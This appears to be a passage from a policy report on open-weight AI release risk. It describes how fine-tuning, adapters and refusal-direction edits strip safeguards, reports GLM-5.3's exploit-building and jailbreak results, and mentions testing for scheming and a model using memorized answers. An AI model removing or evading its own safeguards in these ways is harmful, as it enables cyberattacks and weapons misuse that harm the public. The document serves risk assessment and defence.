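These increases are much smaller than those from harmful examples, but the people affected aren't looking for them. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for high-school students and relies on the original developer's safety work. The tutor gets better at explaining algebra but also becomes willing to help with fraud, and nobody notices. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think most well-meaning developers in this position probably don't know their model has become less safe.

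Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for why harmless fine-tuning weakens safeguards. Neural networks tend to lose learned behaviours when they are trained on new material that doesn't exercise them, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Being helpful can also conflict with being harmless, so training on thousands of examples of compliance may push a model towards complying with everything. Safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently weakened more than the others.

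How much fine-tuning weakens safeguards depends heavily on the data. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that a three-billion-parameter Llama model still refused 97.8% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on school maths problems, but only 49.6% when fine-tuned on Alpaca instead. This fits the second explanation better than the first, because neither data set trains the model to refuse, but only Alpaca teaches it to follow instructions of every kind. The fine-tuning method matters too, as *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that full fine-tuning weakens refusals more than LoRA does on the same model.

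In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 averaged 0.35 on the harmfulness scale after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes a model has to test the new version, because it can't infer from its good intentions or the original developer's test results that the refusals are still there.

### Why refusal is shallow

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. An answer that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse, and one that opens by agreeing usually goes on to help. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compares raw and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, and argues that ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. Further into the answer, the trained model behaves much like the raw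 one. If that is right, fine-tuning can remove the safeguards just by changing how answers begin.

Safety training seems to be shallow because of how developers train models, and the shallowness may not be a fixed property of neural networks. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a method that arranges training in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer. This deeper suppression made the models harder to trick by writing the opening of an answer for them, but that attack is a weaker threat than retraining.

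*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe was fitted to the original models and then applied, unchanged, to fine-tuned versions of eight of them. It could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones in every version when it read the activity at the request itself. When it read the last position before the answer begins, it did worse in the versions that had lost some of their refusals. Harmless fine-tuning seems to leave the recognition of a harmful request intact but weaken its connection to the decision to refuse. The probe can rank versions of one model in this way, but it can't predict how often a given model will comply.

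The direct editing in Dombrowski and colleagues' study supports a similar view. It relies on a 2024 finding that refusal in many chat models depends largely on one pattern of internal activity. Suppressing that pattern removes most refusals but barely affects knowledge or writing quality, which would be hard to do if refusal depended on everything the model had learned.

### Fine-tuning through a provider's service

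When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through its provider's service, the weights stay on the provider's servers, which keeps several checks in place that don't exist for someone fine-tuning a model on their own hardware.

| Stage | On one's own hardware | Through a provider's service |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Nobody else needs to see it | The provider can screen it and add examples of refusals |
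| Method | Any, including direct edits to the weights | Only what the service offers |
| Testing the result | Up to the person who did the training | The provider can test first and withhold a model that fails |
| Use | Out of the developer's sight | The provider can filter and monitor it |
| Once someone finds misuse | Existing copies keep working | The provider can withdraw the model and close the account |

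How well these checks work depends on how well the provider carries them out. Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful requests through three existing content filters, which flagged between 4% and 17% of them. GPT-4, given the same material and the usage policy, gave every example the highest harmfulness rating, so a much better screen was already feasible in 2023. Researchers have also defeated such screening, and several of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite tampered with models through providers' own fine-tuning services.

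Adding safe examples to the fine-tuning data helps, but it doesn't fully restore the original model's safety. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safe examples with 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, far above its original 1.8%. When they fine-tuned the model on the Alpaca dataset, adding 500 safe examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, but adding another 500 didn't lower it further.

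Screening requires the provider to inspect honest customers' data too, so those with confidential records may prefer open weights. Hossain and colleagues note that safety measures during or after fine-tuning require someone with control over the process. Nobody has that control once the weights are published, so any protection has to be in the model before release.

A provider's checks on fine-tuning also lose most of their value if the provider later publishes the model's weights. For example, once the weights of Inkling 2 Small were available for download, anyone who wanted to avoid Thinking Machines Lab's supervision could do the same fine-tuning elsewhere.

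### Why one skilled team is enough

Someone who wants a model without refusals doesn't have to know how to fine-tune one. A single team can remove the refusals and post the result, and Tse and colleagues observe that one such modification can reach a large number of users. With LoRA, the team can distribute a small adapter instead of the whole model. The *Badllama 3* adapter is under 100 megabytes, small enough to share easily, and removes the refusals from any copy of the model once the user attaches it.

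Lermen and colleagues kept their altered weights and training data private, but many others share theirs. Hadley writes that versions stripped of safeguards circulate on the same public sites as the originals and are just as easy to obtain. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel say in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that there are thousands on Hugging Face alone. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

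Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make the process burdensome. But once someone publishes a version with the safeguards removed, nobody else has to repeat the work. If a safeguard costs $100,000 to remove, it will stop almost every individual, yet one hobby group or company with the money could make it useless by publishing the result. Such a safeguard should therefore be judged against the most capable attacker who would share the modified model. Groups that remove safeguards for their own secret use do less damage in this respect, since their version doesn't spread.

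Even with sharing, hardware limits what people can do with the largest models. Dombrowski and colleagues' software could fine-tune models of up to about 300 billion parameters on eight Nvidia H100 processors, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama, they had to use a compressed version and write separate code, and they couldn't perform the direct edit on it at all. Kimi K3's download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), well over twice the combined memory of those eight processors. An adapter for such a model might be small, but anyone using it would still have to run the whole model.

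For this reason, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. That seems right for people who run the model themselves, but Hadley calls size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because someone with the necessary machines could offer a model without safeguards as an online service from a country that tolerates it. Customers would need only an account. The authorities could at least try to trace the service's operator, servers and payments, which a private copy on someone's own machine does not have.

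## Why the first release of a capable base model is a separate risk event

Companies that publish weights tend to publish often, and most of their releases add little to what the public can already do. For example, an update may write better summaries, or a compressed copy may run on cheaper hardware. The first public release of weights with a dangerous ability carries much more risk, because nobody can take that ability back afterwards and every later model built on those weights starts with it.

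### What publication hands over

Open-weight releases are one-directional, as Tse and colleagues put it. A company that publishes a dangerous model cannot correct the mistake, even if it learns of the danger the next day, whereas a company that holds back a harmless model for a month loses only that month. Waiting keeps the choice open, a benefit economists call option value. Information about a model's abilities is most valuable just before release, when it can still change the decision.

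Publishing the weights also gives away the product of the main training run, the most expensive part of the work. A criminal group that would otherwise have to train or steal a model then pays only to remove the model's refusals, which costs very little by comparison. Tse and colleagues count the same saving in computing power, capital and time among the benefits of openness, because it lets small companies build on the best models.

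Every model made from published weights starts with the abilities stored in them. Compressed copies are the closest to the original. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran an eight-bit copy of the Chinese open-weight model and checked that it still matched the developer's published scores on two tests of science and mathematics. The Hugging Face page for the next version, *GLM-5.3*, lists 37 compressed versions, three fine-tuned ones and 410,074 downloads in a month. Fine-tuning and heavy compression can both weaken a skill, but someone who wants that skill will choose a version that kept it.

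Derivatives also inherit a base model's faults. Tse and colleagues warn that when a large share of applications is built on a few open base models, one bias or security weakness can cause failures in many places at once, and a fix helps only the companies that install it.

The capabilities a developer knows about on release day are only a minimum, because people keep finding better prompts, tools and training methods, all of which work on weights that are already public. Japan's AI Safety Institute encountered this in October 2026 when it tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns up to 16 points, with full marks for running code of the attacker's choice.

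GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points on the first run, below the older GLM-5.2's 2.80. According to the logs, it never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings for handling the model's reasoning, such as whether the test software sent earlier reasoning back to it, and the average rose to 8.34. The institute concluded that failing to observe an ability under one set of conditions does not show that an open-weight model lacks it, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). A developer that ran only the first test could have published the model believing it nearly harmless.

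A second release of equal ability adds less risk, because the people who would misuse it can already download the first. It can still add some if the model is smaller, since more people have the hardware to run it, or if its refusals are weaker, since misusers then have less work to do to remove them. Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, has also published GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters against the full model's 753 billion. If Flash were nearly as good at writing attacks, its release would matter despite coming from the same family. Whether a release counts as the first also depends on the ability in question, so a model may be the first of its kind in hacking but far from the first in biology.

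### What waiting is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how irreversibility affects the decision. A developer looks ahead 12 months. An open model produces benefits worth 10 a month, and a closed one produces 6 because fewer people can use and adapt it. The model is dangerous with probability p, and publishing a dangerous model causes a loss of 300. The developer can publish now, or keep the model closed for two months, learn for certain whether it is dangerous, and then publish it only if it is safe.

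| Decision | If the model is safe | If the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 12 × 10 = 120 | 120 − 300 = −180 |
| Wait two months | (2 × 6) + (10 × 10) = 112 | 12 × 6 = 72 |

Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the expected values:

Publish now:  120(1 − p) − 180p = 120 − 300p

Wait:  112(1 − p) + 72p = 112 − 40p

Waiting is better when 260p > 8, where p is the chance that the model is dangerous, so the threshold is about 3%. At 1%, publishing has an expected value of 117 and waiting 111.6. At 10%, publishing has an expected value of 90 and waiting 108. The threshold is low because waiting is only 8 worse than publishing if the model turns out to be safe, but 252 better if it turns out to be dangerous.

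The threshold depends heavily on the size of the loss. It equals 8 / (loss − 40), so a loss of 3,000 lowers it to about 0.3% and a loss of 60 raises it to 40%. Two people who agree on the chance that a model is dangerous can therefore disagree about waiting because one is thinking of an epidemic and the other of more convincing spam.

Several of the example's assumptions favour waiting, especially the assumption that two months of testing always reveals whether a model is dangerous. If testing catches only half of dangerous models, and the developer publishes the rest believing them safe, the threshold doubles to about 6%. If it catches one in ten, the threshold is 31%, and waiting mostly just delays the release. The example also leaves out false alarms. If they kept a fifth of safe models closed, the threshold would again be about 6%.

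The example also wrongly treats a closed model as harmless, as the espionage campaign run through Claude Code shows. But adding a loss of 50 from misuse or theft of a dangerous closed model moves the threshold only to 3.8%, so this assumption matters much less than the quality of the tests. The example also leaves out rivals, who may publish something just as dangerous in the meantime.

Other assumptions favour publishing. The calculation assumes that the two months bring only information, but defenders could also use them to repair software before attackers get the model. It assumes that a dangerous model stays closed until the end of the year, although the developer could open it sooner if defences improved. It also treats a 3% chance of losing 300 as no worse than a certain loss of 9, but most people would accept a larger certain loss to avoid the gamble when the risk is of a disaster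 that falls on others.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is a Beijing company that researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019. It published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 without any of its own test results on the model's hacking ability or safeguards. Nine days later, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers were worried about how cheap and accessible advanced hacking was becoming.

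CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, three weeks after the weights came out, and published it on 17 July. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, both in hacking and overall. The model scored 21.4% on ExploitBench. Three closed American models scored much higher with their outer filters switched off: GPT-5.5 (40.7%), Claude Opus 4.8 (38.1%) and Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview (57.2%). CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February.

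GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI ran it as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks, probably because nothing in the tasks looked openly malicious. CAISI described these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since anyone running their own copy could remove the refusals.

Opinions differed on how much the release of GLM-5.2 mattered. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* compares it with Mythos, a stronger model that Anthropic had kept closed. Saxe argues that cybercrime depends on many tasks, none of which is the main constraint, and that a private AI agent could help with most of them. On this view, a weaker model that criminals can run unobserved may do more damage than a stronger one whose developer controls access. On the test results alone,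 though, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind closed models that anyone could pay to use, so reviewers could reasonably have called its release a moderate risk.

### GLM-5.3

On 14 August, two months after publishing GLM-5.2, Z.ai announced a successor that it considered too good at hacking to publish straight away. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company would hold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

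GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the company expanded its earlier training method. It used reinforcement learning to reward the model for completing long programming jobs in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. Z.ai's staff could not build enough of these workspaces, so the company had AI agents build them, along with some of the reward signals. It deliberately included tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws.

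GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 at finding flaws, as intended, but improved far more at exploiting them. In Z.ai's own tests, the score on CyberGym, which asks models to find and confirm vulnerabilities, rose from 77.2% to 84.5%. The score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, still well below the 76.5% and 78.0% of the best closed models in the comparison. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.2 solved 29 of 869 attack-building tasks within two hours, and GLM-5.3 solved 105. Z.ai writes that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training.

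Z.ai presented the release as a help to defenders. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Hugging Face had already used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents after American models declined to help. But Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. It published the weights after about two weeks, as planned.

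### What testers found after the weights were out

The three sets of ExploitBench results for both models broadly agree, although the testers used different methods. CAISI's and Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.3 combine or select from three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed one.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| CAISI | 21.4% | about 61% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, corrected settings | 21.0% | 52.1% |

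CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 reached the top tier, where an attacker controls what the program does next, on eight of the 41 tasks, compared with none for GLM-5.2 and one for Claude Opus 4.8. The whole run cost an estimated $679, or under $17 a task. 日本時事新聞 also reports the institute's warning that these attacks worked on V8 alone, without the other protections of a real browser.

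Anthropic published its own analysis on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Mythos Preview. On 100 tasks with other open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of cases, and Mythos Preview did so in 6%. GLM-5.2 had scored zero. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200.

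Anthropic sells a competing product and had kept Mythos Preview from the public, so it had reasons to stress the danger of a rival's open release. Its capability figures are believable because Z.ai, in its own tests, and two government bodies also found a large jump. The comparison of safeguards depends more on Anthropic's choice of techniques, although other testers also found GLM-5.3's safeguards weak.

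Irregular, an AI security firm, ran the published weights of GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused nothing and completed three of the 13 at least once. This was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model, though *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models. In a separate test of finding flaws planted in open-source code, GLM-5.3 used code it had memorized in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined.

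Memory could have inflated the ExploitBench scores too, since the flaws in that test are public and the model may have seen them in training. It cannot explain the results of an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, which used software released after the model's weights were public. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports tests of GLM-5.3 on the six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code of its security fixes some time before the repaired version reaches users, and an attacker can work backwards from a fix to the flaw.

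GLM-5.3 did this for all six versions. Each time, it built a web page that copied a file from the computer of anyone who opened the page and sent it to the attacker, without the victim having to click on anything. An attack took up to 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work. However, preparing the experiment had cost more than $100,000, and similar attacks on Chrome failed after comparable spending, so a novice could not simply have downloaded the weights and repeated it.

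### Which release created the risk

Everyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June already had a product of the same main training run as GLM-5.3, so Z.ai's two-week hold in August protected only the extra post-training. A well-funded group could have tried similar post-training in private with the June weights. It would have needed thousands of practice tasks, reliable automatic grading and the machines to train a model of 753 billion parameters. The three public fine-tunes of GLM-5.3 suggest that few outsiders attempt even modest training at this size. Still, the extra training would have cost much less than starting from scratch, and Z.ai itself went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in two months.

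Nobody could have judged the full risk of GLM-5.2 from the June test results. The tests measured the model as it was then, and correctly showed that it was well behind the closed models. Even Z.ai, which had more access to the base model than any outside tester, did not foresee how quickly more post-training would improve the model's hacking. A review before a base model's first release therefore has to account for what later training could add, as well as measure what the model can already do.

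Post-training can itself be the risk event, so a developer should also review any later version that is substantially better at something dangerous, even if its base model is not new. If duties applied only to new base models, Z.ai would have had to assess GLM-5.2 in June but could have released GLM-5.3 in August with no further review, because it had done no new main training run. Yet GLM-5.3 could take control of a program in the Japanese tests, which GLM-5.2 never did. Without Z.ai's release, outsiders would have had to spend heavily on their own training to get that capability.

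GLM-5.3 also casts doubt on the most generous assumption in the waiting example. CAISI's assessment came about five weeks after the August announcement, Anthropic's more than six, and those of Irregular, Epoch AI and the Japanese institute about 11. The two-week hold ended before any of these assessments came out. A longer hold might not have helped, because some outside testers work from the public weights. CAISI had downloaded GLM-5.2 and run it on its own machines, and Irregular used the published version of GLM-5.3. A delay produces the information that justifies it only if the developer gives independent testers enough access during that time.

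### If a rival would publish soon anyway

Developers can object that withholding a model achieves little when a competitor is about to release an equivalent one, and events in 2026 partly support them. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June, but within weeks CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had passed it, with 32% on ExploitBench. In late October, Ament and colleagues expected the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro to be released within days, and early results suggested it might be stronger than GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3's lead among open-weight models may therefore have lasted little more than two months.

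Open-weight models also follow closed ones fairly closely. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index. One developer's restraint can probably delay the spread of a hacking ability by months but not years.

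A delay of a few months still has value, which we can estimate by extending the waiting example. Suppose the loss of 300 builds up evenly, at 25 a month, and a rival will publish an equally dangerous model after six months. The developer's own release then causes only the first six months of harm, or 150. A developer that waits and finds its model dangerous can release it once the rival has published, since keeping it closed no longer prevents anything. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, publishing now is worth 120 − 150p and waiting is worth 112 − 16p, so waiting is better when p exceeds about 6%. If the rival will publish after only two months, the threshold rises to 16%. The objection is therefore a strong argument for publishing when the chance of danger is small, but that chance is no longer small once a developer's own tests have shown that the model can build working attacks,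 as Z.ai's had.

The calculation uses assumptions that favor the objection, namely that the rival will certainly publish and that a second dangerous model adds no harm. A developer is unlikely to know its competitors' plans that well. Rivals also influence each other. If each company publishes because it expects the others to, all of them can reach the dangerous level sooner than any would have chosen alone, and each can truthfully say that its own release made little difference. If an equivalent open model is two months away, holding back also does less harm. Researchers and small companies will soon have most of the benefits whoever publishes it, so a delay would mainly hurt the developer that wanted to be first.

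Reassuring test results can become outdated as quickly as a lead in capability. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 could not run code of its own choosing on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* took this as a sign that the alarm might exceed the threat. In the Japanese institute's corrected test, GLM-5.3 ran code of its own choosing on seven tasks.

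Others accept that dangerous models will spread and want governments to prepare. A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping them from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues for securing government and private computer systems instead. That is probably right in the long run, given how short the gaps have become. But fixing flaws takes time, and delaying the first release can provide it. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview while keeping it closed, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3's attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second flaw that was not yet public. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, about two months after the model that found it became available to download.

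## Testing the worst case before weights are published

Delaying a release helps only if the developer can tell from its tests whether a model is dangerous, and the right test depends on how the developer will release it. A closed developer can test the product as customers will use it, with refusals, filters and monitoring running. If a filter blocks a request for help with a pathogen, the customer gets no help, even if the model could have provided it. With an open-weight model, an attacker can easily replace the tested version with a modified one, so the developer has to find out what a capable person could turn the weights into. The most direct way is a malicious fine-tuning test, in which the developer privately trains its own model for harm and measures the result.

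OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models from August 2025, show how much a model's score can change after more training. One test asks for detailed answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Experts score about 20%. The model scored roughly zero in the form OpenAI published, because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it not to refuse and taught it more biology, it scored higher than the experts.

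*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this kind of analysis as necessary for judging the worst case of any open-weight model. Closed developers also have reason to test without safeguards, because a thief who stole the weights could remove them. But their results mainly show how strong the controls on the server need to be, while results for an open model come close to describing what the public will receive.

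### How OpenAI attacked its own model

OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* begins by describing an attacker with technical skill, good software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to train a comparable model from scratch. The company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, which would cost about $4 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The budget is therefore generous, and the attacker seems to lack expertise more than money.

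OpenAI then trained the model in two ways. Anti-refusal training was an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, held up. Capability training tried to make the model better at the dangerous work itself, using the software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. Most outside researchers who strip safeguards from open models do only the equivalent of anti-refusal training, which shows what a model can already do. Capability training also tests how much more an attacker could teach it.

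The company did this for biology and cybersecurity. It left out AI self-improvement, the third severe risk it tracks, because it thought the model was far from dangerous there and that a little more training would not change this.

OpenAI mainly compared the altered model against the "High" capability level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. OpenAI also compared the altered model with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below High, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. For biology, it used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by tricking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent parts.

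### The biology results

Web browsing had raised earlier models' biology scores, so OpenAI trained gpt-oss to work with a browser. The training material included public question sets, internal data made with specialists, and laboratory procedures with errors that o3 had inserted for the model to find. OpenAI added these procedures because, in early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at finding such errors.

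| Test | Task | Expert baseline | Result for the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Explain the stages of creating a biological threat | 20% | Above the experts; level with the other open-weight models |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in writing | 80% | Below the experts; about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | Below the experts; slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
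| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished procedure | 36.4% | Below the experts; ahead of the other open-weight models |

The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and trailed it on the other three tests. In the model card, which covers a slightly different version, o3 is ahead on tacit knowledge as well. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

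OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them. The true lead of gpt-oss over those models may therefore be smaller than the measured one, which makes the comparison cautious. The larger uncertainty is whether any of these scores predict success in a laboratory, because most of the questions are harmless stand-ins for steps that OpenAI thinks would hold an attacker back, and the model answers them in text.

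### The cybersecurity results

OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or system to retrieve hidden text. These challenges were at high-school level, at college level or of unclassified difficulty. OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions. It also used five simulated networks in which an attack takes several linked steps.

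Capability training made hardly any difference. The gain on professional puzzles was within the margin of error, and the trained version scored three points below o3, according to the model card. Every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints.

Most of the improvement in biology had come from removing refusals and from the browser, but neither helped with hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests. The trained model did not use the browser in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. It mostly failed for reasons unrelated to security knowledge, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools or stopping too early. OpenAI tried three other ways of raising the scores, and none added more than four percentage points.

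Attackers can also try again after a failure. OpenAI estimated the effect by fitting a curve to the model's results:

share of puzzles solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α reflects how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, the attempts are fully independent. If it is lower, retries add less, because the model tends to fail in the same way each time. On this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. Someone searching a private copy of open-source software for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a company's live network probably could not.

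### The decision to publish gpt-oss

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. The company also judged that publishing the weights might slightly increase the help with biology available from open-weight models, but would not increase it substantially. It released the weights on 5 August 2025.

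The comparison with other open models depended partly on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, but the stronger Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the work. Özcan and colleagues object that the company measured its model against a changing baseline, under its own rules and without external oversight.

The complaint about oversight is partly right. The outside reviewers could only advise, and OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, decided whether the evidence was good enough. But OpenAI did show a draft and unpublished details of its method to SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. The changes included a new test based on unpublished laboratory procedures, and they seem to have improved the study.

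### Inkling and Apertus

Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar kind of test before it released Inkling in July 2026. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, outside tests and a fine-tuning study, covering both Inkling and a smaller version. The internal tests included harmful requests in 17 languages, in text, images and sound, paired with harmless ones that looked similar. Four outside organisations had early access:

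- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including on suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognised an evaluation.

For the fine-tuning study, the company trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them through its tests on weapons and hacking. The variants gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models offered. The outside testers also found no abilities that would meaningfully raise the risk, and the company decided that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

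This evidence is weaker than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines gives its conclusions without scores, so outsiders cannot see how close the variants came to being a concern. It also describes training the model only to comply, not to improve at biology or hacking. Part of the gain in OpenAI's biology experiment came from added ability, which a test of compliance alone would have missed.

The developers of Apertus, a fully open multilingual model, use a method that takes fewer resources. They edit the refusals out of each release candidate, then test the edited versions internally and give them to outside evaluators (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026). Other developers would do well to copy this, because outside testers given an unedited candidate can spend much of their time on refusals that an attacker would remove first.

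### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference between the two ways of testing a model its safety gap:

safety gap = dangerous capability without safeguards − dangerous capability with safeguards

No public test pairs truly dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing one would itself be risky, so the researchers multiply a knowledge score by a compliance rate instead. To keep refusals from distorting the knowledge score, their software records whichever of options A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, even if the model would have refused in words.

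Tampering increases dangerous capability more in larger models because they have more knowledge that refusals would otherwise withhold. If tampering raises compliance from 5% to 95%, dangerous capability rises from 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest Llama 3 model and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest.

The evidence covers only the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, and one 70-billion-parameter Llama model complied unusually often before any tampering. The method may also overstate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than the harmless ones used in their place.

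For a decision about publishing weights, the important measure is the model's capability without safeguards. The gap between its results with and without safeguards mainly shows how misleading the ordinary test would have been. If a model never refuses, that gap is zero, however dangerous the model is. GLM-5.2 came close to this in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, refusing none of the hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test, and so could not measure its hacking ability.

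### What tampering reveals that prompts miss

Question-and-answer tests can miss a model's worst answers even when the tester tries hard to get past the safeguards. There are more possible prompts of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so the worst answer a tester finds is only a lower limit on how bad the model's answers can be. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, borrow a principle from structural engineering. Engineers design buildings for loads several times greater than they expect, and evaluators can likewise put a model under more stress than prompts alone would cause.

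The researchers applied eight methods of unlearning to a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge, here knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They saved the model at several points during training and added one published example, which gave them 65 versions. They attacked each version with five methods that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or internal activity.

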